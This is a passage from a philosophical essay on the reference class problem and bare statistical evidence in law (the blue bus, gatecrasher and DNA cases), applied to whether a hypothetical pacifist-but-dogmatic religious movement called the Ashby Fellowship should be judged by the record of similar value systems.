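Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001), in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?*, trace the difficulty in the Shonubi case to the choice of class. Shonubi belonged to the class of Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at Kennedy Airport, but he also belonged to many others, including toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, who presumably carry no heroin on an average trip abroad. Nobody would use that class for a man known to have smuggled heroin, but other choices are harder to dismiss, such as smugglers on their first trip or smugglers with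 regular jobs. They argue that a probability calculated from one class leaves out any doubt about whether it was the right class. The government's 75 percent, for example, depends on the assumption that Shonubi's earlier loads were like seven random draws from the 117, and the 100,000 repetitions do not test that assumption.

### Choosing between classes

An obvious response is to use everything known about the case. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. A doctor following this advice would look for figures on Englishmen with consumption who had moved to Madeira and ignore the two broader groups.

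Suppose that four of the 100 systems in the example were both dogmatic and pacifist, and that one of the four caused mass suffering. The rate for this class is 25 percent, well below the threshold, so the Fellowship keeps its share. But with only four cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from less than 1 percent to about 81 percent, which includes the objector's 80 percent. Anyone who insists on more data has to return to a broader class, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine whether to drop "dogmatic" or "pacifist."

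Narrowing the class further, to dogmatic, ascetic, religious pacifists who run farms and schools, might leave only the Fellowship. Kotsoglou (2022) objects in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that a class with one member is no longer a reference class, because it has lost the generality that made it useful. Its frequency is either zero or one, and nobody can know which without knowing what the Fellowship would do.

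The law professor Edward Cheng proposed a more practical method. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, borrows from model selection, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing between rival ways of describing data. A judge doesn't have to find the best of all possible classes, only the better of those that the two sides propose. The main technique he discusses is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

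AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates that a classification has to estimate, and L is the probability of the past outcomes given those rates. A lower score is better. The first term penalizes complicated classifications, because a classification that divides past cases finely enough can fit them perfectly and still predict badly.

The method gives a striking result for the Fellowship. Of the 36 dogmatic systems in the example that were not pacifist, 31 caused mass suffering. None of the six undogmatic pacifist systems did, and eight of the remaining 54 did. These are the scores for three ways of dividing the 100 systems:

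| Classification | Rates to estimate | AIC score | Rate for the Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist or not | 2 | 133.7 | 10% |
| Dogmatic or not | 2 | 91.2 | 80% |
| Both features together | 4 | 86.8 | 25% |

If the objector proposes dogmatism and the Fellowship's representatives propose pacifism, the objector wins easily and the Fellowship loses its share. If the representatives instead propose both features together, they win and the Fellowship keeps its share, even though the Fellowship and the historical record are the same in both cases.

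Cheng could reply that skill always matters in a trial, and that courts tolerate this. But a convention on the long-term future might have hundreds of parties proposing classes, or might consider a system that has nobody to represent it. The convention could test every combination of features, but with only 100 cases some combination would probably fit well by luck. The winning figure of 25 percent is also still based on four systems. In *The objective Bayesian conceptualisation of proof and reference class problems*, Franklin looks to data mining research on which features are relevant for prediction. This could help discard features such as the color of a movement's flag, but it needs plenty of data, and few value systems have held power.

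Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo had already raised a more basic objection in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* (2007). They argued that nothing in nature marks one class as the right one, and that people prefer a class because of what they want to find out. A formula for the strength of evidence therefore doesn't measure a fixed property of the evidence, since the result changes with the class. Rhee (2007), in *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class*, similarly calls the objectivity of such figures illusory. Allen and Pardo would have courts compare the explanations that each side offers for the evidence as a whole. For the Fellowship, that means asking whether a sincere vow or a lack of opportunity better explains its forty peaceful years.

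Statistics alone can't determine which reference class to use, but some choices are better than others. An insurer that priced life insurance by the first letter of the customer's name would soon lose money to one that used age. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools work well for making a great many predictions at once, even though they can't settle the correct probability for any single case. Insurers make that many predictions, but people deciding which value systems may share in the future would make perhaps a few dozen decisions, and they might never learn whether they were right to exclude a system.

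A figure that is accurate across many cases can still mislead about one of them. A score is calibrated for a group if, for example, eight in ten of the members with a score of 0.8 turn out to have the predicted feature. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) points out that people belong to many groups, so calibration within some of them doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone who receives it. In the example, a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated for the 40 dogmatic systems taken together but far too high for the four that were also pacifist.

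The reference class problem would matter little if all the plausible classes gave similar rates. If religious, dogmatic, ascetic and pacifist systems had each caused mass suffering 90 percent of the time, and so had the few known systems with several of these features, the objector would not need to choose among the classes. So before relying on a rate, the objector should have to show that it stays about the same under reasonable changes to the class, and the 80 percent rate in the example does not.

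### How many value systems have there been?

All these calculations count value systems as separate cases, like buses or smugglers, but movements split, merge and borrow from one another. A dozen communist governments, for example, don't provide a dozen independent tests of communism. The Soviet Union helped to install several of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and Mao's party took much of its doctrine and organization from the Soviet one.

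Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton objected that some societies might have copied their customs from others or inherited them from a common source, in which case Tylor had fewer independent cases than he thought.

Suppose that 30 of the 40 dogmatic systems are branches of one tradition and that all 30 caused mass suffering. The other ten are unrelated to that tradition and to each other, and two of them caused mass suffering. Counting every branch gives 32 destructive systems out of 40, or 80 percent. Counting the large tradition once gives three out of 11, or about 27 percent. The Fellowship exceeds the threshold only if the objector counts every branch.

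*Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, an unsigned draft paper, identifies a similar ambiguity in the blue bus case. In its example, someone has scribbled in a library book, and the only suspects are Annie, who owns 80 pens, and Bob, who owns 20. Each is equally likely to be guilty, even though Annie owns 80 percent of the pens, because the culprit decided to scribble before picking up a pen. The draft argues that the same may be true of the buses. If every bus had the same chance of an accident, the company with 80 percent of the buses is 80 percent likely to be responsible. But if the crash resulted from something a company did, such as hiring an incompetent driver, the probability may be only one half, according to the draft, however many buses each company has.

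The draft's rule is to start counting at the level where the cause lies. If the 30 branches became violent because of a doctrine in their common founding text, the objector should count the tradition once. If the leaders of each branch chose violence for their own reasons, the case for counting the branches separately is stronger. The objector would therefore have to know why the branches became violent, and historians often disagree about that.

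The draft's arithmetic also implies that a single crash can be more likely to have come from the smaller company. Suppose exactly one of the two companies has a careless policy that gives each of its buses a 5 percent chance of crashing, and the other company's buses never crash. If exactly one bus has crashed, the probability that it belonged to the larger company is only 0.16, because a careless company with 80 buses would probably have had several crashes. For the same reason, a single atrocity in a tradition with 80 branches may be weaker evidence against its founding doctrine than a single atrocity in a tradition with two branches.

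### When a movement reforms

Counting value systems also requires deciding when one system ends and another begins. In 1534, radical Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster. They expelled people who refused to be rebaptized, introduced polygamy and executed opponents. A besieging army retook the city the following year. Soon afterward, a Dutch priest named Menno Simons left the Catholic Church and became a leader of Anabaptists who rejected violence. His followers became known as Mennonites. Their enemies long cited Münster to justify persecuting them.

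If Anabaptism counts as one value system, then it once ruled a city, Münster, and behaved terribly. Counting the Mennonites separately seems much fairer to them, since they never ruled Münster and explicitly rejected what happened there. But if a new name and a new statement of principles were enough to create a new system, any violent movement could escape its record by adopting them.

The answer depends on what makes a value system the same over time, which could be its founding text, its members, its institutions or what it teaches people to do. If it is the text, the Fellowship would always be the same system, because its text can't change. But its members could come to read the passage about outsiders as a metaphor, as followers of other religions have done with harsh passages in their scriptures. If it is what the Fellowship teaches, that change could make it a different system even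 with the same text.

### Types defined by their outcome

A type can look dangerous because its definition includes the danger. For example, the objector could define a "militant" system as a dogmatic system that has committed mass violence. All 32 militant systems in the example caused mass suffering. This is no use in judging the Fellowship, because nobody can tell whether it is militant in this sense until it has committed mass violence or had ample opportunity to do so.

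Classifying a value system as ideological fanaticism need not be circular in the same way, because people can announce their willingness to kill long before they are able to, as Hitler and Lenin did. But, as with the Indonesian purges, researchers should not infer that willingness from the killing. Speeches and texts from before a movement gained power are better evidence.

Even on such evidence, the Fellowship is a borderline case. Its harsh doctrine about outsiders could be read as a willingness to use violence, which would make it fanatical, but its members vow never to bear arms. A separate question is whether a type defined by its members' goals supports a stronger inference than one defined by outward features. It might, because goals may help to cause what the members do.

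### When the judges belong to the type

The people who choose the class have value systems of their own. One reader of the fanaticism essay warned that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, could produce fanatics. The reader's worry was that someone inclined to dogmatic certainty could calculate that an almost infinite future good justifies any means now. The person who replied agreed and quoted a footnote from the essay saying that even effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, might risk becoming fanatical.

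People who think the long-term future matters enormously are especially likely to want a say in how to divide it. If they define the dangerous type as "systems whose followers believe that a vast future good outweighs present harms," their own system may belong to it. If they add "and who refuse to revise their beliefs," they can exempt their own system and still exclude the Fellowship. The added condition may be justified, because people who are willing to revise their beliefs are plausibly less dangerous. But they would have an incentive to look for such a condition even if it had no bearing on how dangerous a system is.

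They could guard against this by choosing the definition before they know which systems it covers, or by asking people with very different values to judge them by it. Neither precaution would remove the difficulty, because many destructive movements have also proposed to permanently deny a rival value system any say. An objector who judges the Fellowship by the record of similar value systems has to accept that its representatives may group him with people who wanted to shut their rivals out forever, and ask what most of those people did with power.

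## Does a base rate lack something that other evidence has?

In a series of experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether people refuse to find against the blue bus company because they doubt the 80 percent figure. Participants acted as jurors in a version of the case with two bus companies. Some learned that the defendant ran 80 percent of the buses on the road. Others heard from a witness who identified the bus as the defendant's and who was right about 80 percent of the time. Both groups put the probability that the defendant's bus was responsible at roughly 80 percent. But most of those who heard the witness would have made the company pay, compared with a small minority of those who had the traffic figure.

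Wells also tested evidence from tire tracks. When jurors learned that the tracks at the scene matched 80 percent of the defendant's buses and 20 percent of the other company's, they again gave a probability near 80 percent, but most would not find the defendant liable. Many more would find it liable when an official testified that, based on the tracks, he believed the bus was the defendant's. Wells proposed that people want evidence whose truth depends on the disputed fact. The official's belief would be false if the bus belonged to the other company, but the percentages would still be correct.

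These results show that people don't decide by probability alone, but they don't show whether people should. Many philosophers think people shouldn't, because a base rate lacks some quality, other than probability, that evidence needs to support a verdict. Fratantonio, in *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, calls the search for this quality the Epistemic Project. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, point out that an explanation based on such a quality would apply far beyond the courtroom, whereas one based on how courts work might not. If a base rate is defective as evidence, it should be just as defective when someone uses it against the Ashby Fellowship.

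### Evidence that depends on the facts

In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that evidence is individualized when it was caused in part by the fact it supports. If a blue bus hit the plaintiff, its color caused the witness to say "blue," but the company's share of the traffic was not causally connected to the accident. Thomson thought this causal link guarantees that a correct verdict is not correct merely by luck.

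Blome-Tillmann offers a counterexample to Thomson's view in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*. Hannah climbs the fence at a rodeo, and people in the ticket line see her and follow, so that only 300 of the 1,000 spectators pay. The organizers pick Hannah at random and sue her based on that figure. Her gatecrashing helped cause the figure, yet the case against her seems no better than the case against any other spectator. Thomson could reply that the causal link has to be of an appropriate kind, but then she needs to explain which kinds are appropriate. Enoch and Fisher add that if nobody had bought a ticket, a court could be certain, without any such link, that each spectator gatecrashed. They consider Thomson's exception for certainty ad hoc.

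Taken literally, Thomson's condition would rule out every forecast about the Fellowship, because suffering that hasn't happened can't have caused any evidence. But forecasts often rely on a common cause instead. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm because low pressure causes both. Similarly, if a doctrine led earlier value systems to commit atrocities and the Fellowship holds the same doctrine, that doctrine is a common cause connecting the statistic with the prediction. Except in odd cases like Hannah's, no common cause connects a spectator with the strangers who climbed the fence.

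Enoch and Fisher, who developed their view with Levi Spectre, appeal to sensitivity instead. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. They illustrate this with two lottery tickets. The first had a one in a million chance of winning, and you haven't seen the results. The second had better odds, but you have read the winning number in a newspaper and it isn't yours. Allowing for misprints, the chance that the second ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say that you know the second ticket lost but not that the first one did. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number and you would have believed something else, whereas if the first had won, you would still think it had lost.

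The blue bus case works the same way. If the bus had been red, a fairly reliable witness would probably not have called it blue, but the company's market share would have been the same. A court that relied on the market share would therefore have found against the company even if the company was innocent.

Blome-Tillmann objects that sensitivity can arise by accident. In his example, Sarah is walking to the pub to watch a game she can't afford to attend when she sees people gatecrashing the stadium and joins them. A security camera photographs her inside, where 70 percent of the spectators are gatecrashers, and the organizers have no other evidence. If Sarah hadn't gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. So the court's belief that she gatecrashed is sensitive, although the evidence is just as statistical as before.

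One could reply that the test should hold the court's method fixed. If the court judges Sarah from her photograph and the 70 percent figure, it would reach the same verdict if she had paid. Blome-Tillmann answers that the result depends on how one describes the method. If the method is to judge whoever appears in the photographs, the court would not have judged Sarah had she gone to the pub. He also points out that no false belief can be sensitive. If the standard of proof required sensitive beliefs, a court could never meet it when finding against an innocent person. Yet courts do meet it in such cases, for example when a good witness makes an honest mistake.

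Enoch and Fisher claim more modestly that sensitivity captures the difference between the two kinds of evidence often enough in the central cases. They also doubt that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake, and defend courts' reluctance to rely on statistical evidence by appealing to the incentives that verdicts give people to obey the law.

Whether the objector's belief that the Fellowship is dangerous is sensitive depends on what would have to be different for the Fellowship to be harmless. The record of earlier systems would be the same, but he applies that record to the Fellowship because of what it teaches. If the teaching is what makes such systems dangerous, a harmless Fellowship would most likely teach something else, and he would not have put it in type T, so his belief would be sensitive. But perhaps the Fellowship could easily be harmless without changing its teaching,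 for example if its members left all punishment to their god. In that case, he would believe it was dangerous even if it were harmless.

### How easily the verdict could be wrong

Duncan Pritchard's account concerns how easily a court could make a mistake. As Fratantonio explains it, an outcome is risky in his sense if the world would have to change only a little for it to happen, even if it is improbable. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but it would win if a few balls fell differently. Pritchard thinks evidence meets a standard of proof only if it rules out this kind of risk that the court will find against an innocent party. Very little would have to change for a red bus to have been on the street instead of a blue one. He thinks much more would have to change for a witness to be wrong about the color, as would happen if the Red Bus Company had painted one of its buses blue to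 make trouble for its rival.

Fratantonio objects that courts can't apply this test. She imagines a witness, Hally, who is prone to color hallucinations, although neither Hally nor the court knows it. On Pritchard's account, the court should not rely on Hally because she could easily be wrong, but it has no way of finding this out. Pritchard could say that what matters is how remote a mistake seems. Fratantonio then imagines a judge who has just seen a film with an Italian villain and can't help thinking that Mario, an honest witness, might be lying. Under this version of the test, the company's liability would depend on which film the judge had seen, and it shouldn't.

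Both problems are worse for value systems. Nobody can inspect the nearby possibilities in which the Fellowship holds power, so the objector would have to rely on his imagination. A peaceful outcome will seem far-fetched to him if he has been reading about Stalin, and obvious if he has lived next to one of the Fellowship's farms for forty years.

Georgi Gardiner suggests that evidence should address the relevant ways a claim might be false. Her complaint about statistics, as Ross summarizes it, is that they fail to eliminate salient possibilities of error. A court hearing the blue bus case doesn't have to consider whether someone repainted a bus, unless there is some sign of it. But it does have to consider whether the bus came from another company, and the market share doesn't eliminate that possibility. One worry is that somebody has to decide which possibilities are relevant, and people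 with different fears will choose differently. A defender of Gardiner's view could reply that courts already do this whenever they decide which doubts are reasonable.

The most obvious alternative is that the Fellowship would carry on as it has for forty years. The 80 percent figure for other systems doesn't address this. The objector would need a reason to think the members have been peaceful only because they lacked the means to be violent.

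### Knowledge and verdicts

In 1902 Maine's highest court held that a plaintiff needs "evidence other than a majority of chances." Gardiner's *Legal Evidence and Knowledge* sets out an explanation of why this might be right, which is that legal proof requires knowledge of the defendant's culpability and nobody can get that knowledge from bare statistics. Lotteries support the second premise, since few people would say you know your ticket lost just because the odds were long.

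The claim that proof requires knowledge, which Clayton Littlejohn has argued for in criminal cases, is harder to defend. Nobody can know something false, so a jury that convicted an innocent person on excellent evidence would have failed to meet the standard, however careful it was. Blome-Tillmann prefers a weaker requirement, that the evidence make it probable that the court knows. If a witness is right 70 percent of the time, her testimony may have a 70 percent chance of giving the court knowledge, while a market share has no chance of doing so, even at 99 percent.

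Sarah Moss has a different solution. She thinks that people can know probabilities, so a civil court needs to know only that the company is probably responsible. Moss says that a market share of 80 percent isn't enough for the court to know this, because of a norm she calls the rule of consideration, which is roughly to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a generalization. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that her account depends crucially on this norm, which is moral. If he is right, Moss hasn't found a purely epistemic defect in statistics, and her account protects the Fellowship only if a value system is owed the same consideration as a person.

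The knowledge accounts allow that someone could know what the Fellowship would do. People know many things about events that haven't happened. For example, they know that a glass vase will break if dropped on a stone floor, because they know what glass is like. The objector may think he knows what the Fellowship is like in the same way.

### When a mistake needs explaining

Martin Smith's account best captures this thought. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if, given the evidence, it would be less normal for the claim to be false than true, in the sense that its being false would need more explanation. If a table looks red but isn't, there has to be some reason beyond the fact that appearances sometimes mislead, such as red lighting or tinted glasses. Likewise, if a police officer testifies that she saw John climb the fence and he didn't, there must be some explanation, such as that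 she lied or mistook someone else for him. But if 70 percent of the spectators gatecrashed and John did not, he simply belongs to the other 30 percent, and there is nothing further to explain.

Smith would add normic support to the standard of proof, so that a plaintiff would need evidence that provides it as well as a high enough probability. The blue bus company would then escape liability, because a red bus does not call for explanation on a street where 20 percent of the buses are red. Enoch and Fisher accept that the difference is real, but they object that nobody has a good theory of what calls for explanation.

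In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann objects that statistics sometimes do give normic support. In his example, climate change threatens 98 percent of insect species but not the bark beetle. An entomologist would find that surprising and want to know what protects the beetle. But if someone picks an insect at random and gets a bark beetle, nobody needs to explain why the pick was one of the 2 percent. Blome-Tillmann suggests that Smith's treatment of the gatecrashers seems right because the organizers picked John at random.

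He then describes a defendant who was not picked at random. Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, attends a bullfight at which only 300 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Flyers in the arena show that opponents of bullfighting organized the gatecrashing. In surveys, 86 percent of people his age and 83 percent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities disapprove of bullfighting. If Luis paid, his attendance needs an explanation, perhaps that his sister was performing or that he was writing a term paper, whereas it needs no further explanation if he gatecrashed as a protester. So the statistics appear to give normic support to the claim that Luis gatecrashed, yet it would still be wrong to make him pay.

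Smith's defenders can reply that Luis had some reason for attending whether or not he paid. His reason for paying might be harder to discover, but that does not mean his paying needs more explanation. Silva credits this reply to a referee in *Legal Standards of Proof*.

Silva therefore builds a case that avoids this reply. Luis now belongs to the Jones family, who have sent someone to protest at almost every bullfight for 15 years. The guards know every family member's face and almost always turn away the one who comes, who then almost always gatecrashes. Photographs show Luis at a bullfight, but he had never been seen at one before, and the guards can't remember whether they stopped him. He says he wore a hat and glasses and bought a ticket because he wanted to see for himself what his family objected to.

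If Luis is telling the truth, there must be some explanation of how he got past guards who knew his face, such as a fight that distracted them or an unusually clever disguise. So the evidence both normically supports the claim that he gatecrashed and makes it probable. Silva still thinks a court should not hold Luis liable on the basis of his family's history. Smith's standard would allow this, so Silva concludes that the standard needs a more specific kind of normic support.

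### What people are disposed to do

Silva finds that kind in evidence about character. He has seen his mother lock her car thousands of times, and he knows that she means to keep doing so. When he hears that she is at the grocery store, he concludes that her car is locked. This inference is statistical, since it relies on how often she has locked the car before, but it seems to give him knowledge. If the car turns out to be unlocked, something must have gone wrong; she may have been in a hurry or pressed the wrong button on her remote.

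Silva's mother differs from a lottery, in Silva's view, because she has a goal-directed disposition to lock her car. A thing has a goal-directed disposition to do something if it tends to do it and doing so is part of what makes it a good, or properly functioning, thing of its kind. A toaster tends to toast bread, and one that doesn't is defective. Properly functioning agents act on their choices unless they change their minds or something prevents them. Silva's mother is disposed to choose to lock her car, so she is disposed to lock it.

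A tendency alone does not give the kind of support that Silva has in mind. Hearts make a whooshing sound when they pump blood, but a heart that pumped silently would not be defective. A fair lottery with a million tickets almost never selects ticket number 12, but when it does, nothing has malfunctioned. Long odds alone therefore don't give that support, however long they are.

He proposes that a claim meets the civil standard if its probability exceeds some threshold and the evidence for it includes knowledge of a goal-directed disposition that gives the claim normic support. Eyewitness testimony passes this test because people have a goal-directed disposition to perceive the world correctly. Luis's family history fails because it shows only that he was disposed to become a protester, since children tend to adopt their parents' causes, and nobody knows that he became one. The prison yard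 evidence also fails. In Silva's version, 99 of the 100 prisoners attacked the guard, but this doesn't show whether Jamie, the defendant, was inclined to attack anyone, since he might be in prison for a nonviolent crime such as tax evasion.

Silva discusses trials, not value systems, but his distinction identifies the most important difference between the Fellowship and a spectator at the rodeo. Sitting in the stands doesn't make anyone climb a fence, and the honest and dishonest spectators may have nothing in common except where they are sitting. A doctrine, however, can give its followers reasons to act. If people sincerely intend to make unbelievers suffer and then gain the power to do it, we would need a special explanation only if they held back.

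How much this helps the objector depends on how he defines the type. Suppose the type consists of systems whose followers have resolved to torture unbelievers as soon as they can. If one of these systems took power and tortured nobody, a historian would want to know whether its followers had changed their minds or someone had stopped them. A high rate of mass suffering among such systems would be a statistic about people carrying out their plans, much like the record of Silva's mother and her car.

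Types based on ancestry are different. The Mennonites' critics might have argued that people tend to absorb the outlook of their predecessors, in this case the rulers of Münster. At most, this would have shown that the Mennonites were in Luis's position of being disposed to acquire violent aims, not that they had any.

An observer learns even less from a label. The Nazi party had "workers" in its name, as many peaceful parties have had, and nobody needs an explanation of why those other parties didn't commit genocide. If most parties with a certain word in their names had turned out to be murderous, that would be a reason to look for what else they had in common. Until someone found it, an exception would need no more explanation than a paying customer at the rodeo does.

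A type defined by how people hold their beliefs, such as dogmatism, is harder to judge because its effect depends on what those beliefs are. Being dogmatic doesn't involve wanting anyone to suffer, but it can make people less likely to stop when their plans go wrong. If the Fellowship's members are dogmatic about their vow never to bear arms, however, their dogmatism makes violence less likely.

Type T combines dogmatism with harsh doctrines about outsiders. The Fellowship's text teaches that outsiders deserve to suffer, but it doesn't teach that members should make them suffer. Many religious people have believed that sinners deserve hell and have left the punishment to God. The objector could argue that people with such beliefs tend to act on them once they have the chance. He may be right, but then he is claiming that the members are disposed to acquire a harmful goal, and Silva's treatment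 of Luis suggests that such a disposition is not enough. The objector would have a much better case if the text told members to punish outsiders and they had agreed to.

That better case would no longer rely on a base rate alone. Putting a system in a type defined by a harmful goal requires evidence about what that particular system's followers intend, such as its internal orders or what it teaches its children. The statistic then helps to estimate how often people with that goal carry it out. At the rodeo, by contrast, the organizers can show that A is a spectator by pointing at his seat, without learning anything about whether he paid.

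Extending Silva's idea in this way raises three other difficulties. The first is that it's unclear whether a value system can have goals, since its followers may understand their text in many different ways. If the Fellowship has a council whose decisions its members carry out, it might count as an agent in its own right. A loose tradition with no leaders probably wouldn't, so the objector would have to show that the goal is common among whichever followers would control its share.

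Bayle's doubt that people live by their principles also applies here, since Silva's account requires a disposition to choose, not just a professed belief. The objector can reply that a large gap between principles and conduct would show up in the base rate. If 80 percent of the systems with a certain goal acted on it, their followers evidently meant it. But the objector's figure would then have to come from systems with that goal, not from the broader type T.

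The last difficulty concerns the Fellowship's peaceful record. Philosophers say a disposition is masked when something keeps it from showing. A glass in protective packaging is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it. Silva points out that a prisoner with a tendency to attack guards might not do so when he is about to be released. The objector could say that weakness has masked the Fellowship's violent disposition for forty years, and that a share of the future would end that weakness. This is possible, but the claim that a disposition is masked assumes that it exists, and one would also expect forty peaceful years from people who had no wish to hurt anyone.

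Even a system with a plainly harmful goal might fail Silva's probability condition. In the hypothetical country based on Harff's model, mass killing was less likely than not even when the ruling elite had an exclusionary ideology. Not every such elite had a fixed plan to kill, so the rate may be higher among those that did. But knowing why a group might kill doesn't show that it probably will, and a convention that required a probability above one half would still require evidence that the probability was that high.

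### Could probability be enough?

Some writers think nothing is missing from statistical evidence, or at least nothing that should affect a verdict. Fratantonio counts Brian Hedden, Mark Colyvan and David Papineau among the defenders of legal probabilism, the view that a standard of proof is simply a probability. Defenders of this view value accurate verdicts and ask which rule would promote accuracy. In Fratantonio's version of the blue bus case, the company runs 90 percent of the buses, while a witness would be right 70 percent of the time. Over 100 such cases, a court that relied on the traffic figure would make about 10 mistakes, and one that relied on the witness about 30. A court that rejected every claim based on the traffic figure would make about 90.

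Krauss argues on similar grounds in *Statistical Evidence* (2022) that statistics should be enough for a conviction or a civil ruling. Krauss observes that philosophers have mostly objected that statistics lack some epistemic virtue, without showing that the lack makes verdicts less accurate. The same challenge applies to value systems. If ten systems of type T are considered for a share of the future and the 80 percent rate applies to them, a convention that ignores the rate would let in about eight that go on to cause mass suffering. Anyone who defends that result has to explain why sensitivity or normic support matters enough to justify it.

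Courts are less consistent than the blue bus case suggests. Enoch and Fisher describe *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, in which a truck with a Hertz logo had caused an accident. Hertz owned 90 percent of the yellow trucks that carried its logo, and a Michigan appeals court allowed a presumption that it owned this one, though Richard Posner disputes that the evidence was purely statistical. In an Illinois case, a bolt failed on an aircraft that the plaintiff had built from a kit. The kit's maker bought 90 percent of its bolts from one supplier, and the appeals court held that this could support an inference about where the bolt came from. Jonathan Koehler found appeals courts more receptive to base rates when evidence about the particular case was impossible to obtain, or when the reference class shared particular features with the case. The objector could claim that the first condition holds for what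 the Fellowship would do in power. Whether the second holds depends on how closely the earlier systems resemble the Fellowship.

DNA evidence is an even harder problem for the view that statistics are never enough. Ross notes that some writers who oppose bare statistics make an exception when the chance of error is tiny, as with a DNA match that is notionally accurate to 0.9999999. But if statistics lack something other than probability, it's hard to see why more probability should make up for it. One answer is that a DNA match differs from a market share. If the suspect hadn't left the sample, his profile would almost certainly not have matched it, so a belief based on the match may well be sensitive. DNA evidence is harder to accommodate on Smith's account, since a coincidental match seems to need no more explanation than a lottery win.

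The figure can also mislead. Fratantonio mentions that the real culprit may have a matching profile that isn't in the database. Suppose that 60 million other people could have left a sample, and that each has a one in ten million chance of matching it. We would expect about six of them to match. If everyone was equally likely to have left the sample before we considered the match, and there is no other evidence, the probability that the suspect left it is only about one in seven. So some of the reluctance to convict on a match alone may be mathematically justified.

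A DNA profile is a combination of statistics. Suppose, for simplicity, that one person in ten shares each of seven genetic markers with the sample, and that the markers are independent. The chance that a random person matches on all seven is then one in ten million. Nobody would convict someone on a single marker, but the seven together are strong evidence. This casts doubt on the idea that no number of base rates can add up to proof.

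The objector might try to combine the features of a value system in the same way. In the earlier example of 100 systems, 40 percent caused mass suffering, which gives odds of 2 to 3. The rate among dogmatic systems was 80 percent, or 4 to 1, so being dogmatic multiplied the odds by six. The rate among pacifist systems was 10 percent, or 1 to 9, so being pacifist divided the odds by six. If the two features worked independently, they would cancel out, and a dogmatic pacifist system would have a 40 percent chance of causing mass suffering. Geneticists can check whether markers are independent by looking at thousands of people, but the objector would have only four dogmatic pacifist systems to look at.

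Fratantonio doubts that any purely epistemic account will succeed. She thinks a good one must identify a quality that testimony has and bare statistics lack, give courts a reason to care about that quality that fits the purpose of a trial, and be something courts can apply. She argues that the accounts of Pritchard, Smith and Gardiner each fail at least one of these requirements. She also questions the comparison with lotteries, where intuitions are less uniform than philosophers often assume. In one set of studies, people judged the belief that a ticket had lost to be more justified when the lottery was larger, which suggests that high probability does provide some justification. She recommends focusing on the values that verdicts serve rather than on the quality of the evidence.

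For value systems, though, even a probabilist has reason to care about what causes the base rate. A rate that results from what followers want is more likely to hold when they control a share of the long-term future than one that results from the wars and collapsing states in which their movements took power. If the 80 percent rate for type T comes from a goal that the Fellowship's members share, it could even be too low, because they might have much more power than any earlier government and nobody able to stop them.

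## Is it unfair to judge a value system by what others of its type did?

A base rate might be good evidence and still be unfair to use against someone. Most jurors in Wells's experiments refused to make the bus company pay even though they thought it was probably responsible. Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, argues that people object to verdicts based on bare statistics because such verdicts would wrong the defendant, and that a theory that faults only the court's reasoning leaves this out. Thomson thought such a verdict unjust because it would depend on luck. The legal scholar Ho Hock Lai wrote that in reaching it "we gamble on the facts at his expense."

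These writers were thinking of people and companies on trial. Whether their explanations also apply to a value system depends on what the wrong is and who suffers it.

### Freedom to act differently

Wasserman (1991) argues in *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability* that statistical proof wrongs a defendant by failing to respect his autonomy. In his view, if a court infers that a spectator climbed the fence from the fact that most of the crowd did, it treats him as bound to behave like the others, although he was free to buy a ticket.

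Pundik (2008), in *Statistical evidence and individual litigants*, compares this with Adrian Zuckerman's view that such a verdict holds the spectator liable as part of a crowd, despite the legal system's commitment to individualized justice. Pundik thinks both views are promising but have substantial deficiencies that would need fixing before anyone used the views to restrict statistical evidence.

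Wasserman's argument has at least two weak points. It doesn't fit the blue bus case, where the 80 percent figure measures the company's share of the buses, not anyone's choices. And predicting what free people will do isn't always disrespectful. Silva expects his mother to lock her car, and she has no reason to feel insulted.

In later work, Pundik argues more narrowly that a court contradicts itself if it finds a person culpable by inferring his conduct from a generalization about similar people. In his view, the court has to treat the conduct as free to find the person culpable, but to make the inference it has to treat the conduct as the product of something he shares with those people. An insurer who uses the same generalization to set a premium avoids the contradiction, because he isn't holding anyone culpable.

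Kotsoglou sees the demand for specific evidence as a political decision that reflects values such as personal autonomy, not as a scientific claim. If he is right, a convention on the long-term future would have to decide whether it shares those values, because no discovery about statistics could settle the question.

### Who would be wronged?

A set of commitments has no autonomy to disrespect, so if excluding the Ashby Fellowship wrongs anyone, it wrongs the 3,000 members. Some of them are presumably children born on the Fellowship's farms, and a few may privately reject the passage about outsiders.

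The members of a value system also decide what its doctrine means in practice, and members have sometimes changed a doctrine that looked fixed. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned as an error the view that everyone is free to profess the religion he considers true. In the 1950s an American Jesuit, John Courtney Murray, argued that Catholics could accept religious freedom, and his superiors told him to stop writing about it. He later helped draft the Second Vatican Council's 1965 declaration affirming a right to religious freedom. Anyone who judged from the record of earlier Catholic governments that the Church would never affirm this right would have been wrong, because of what Murray and others chose to do. But the change took a century, and people who might suffer in the meantime could reasonably refuse to wait.

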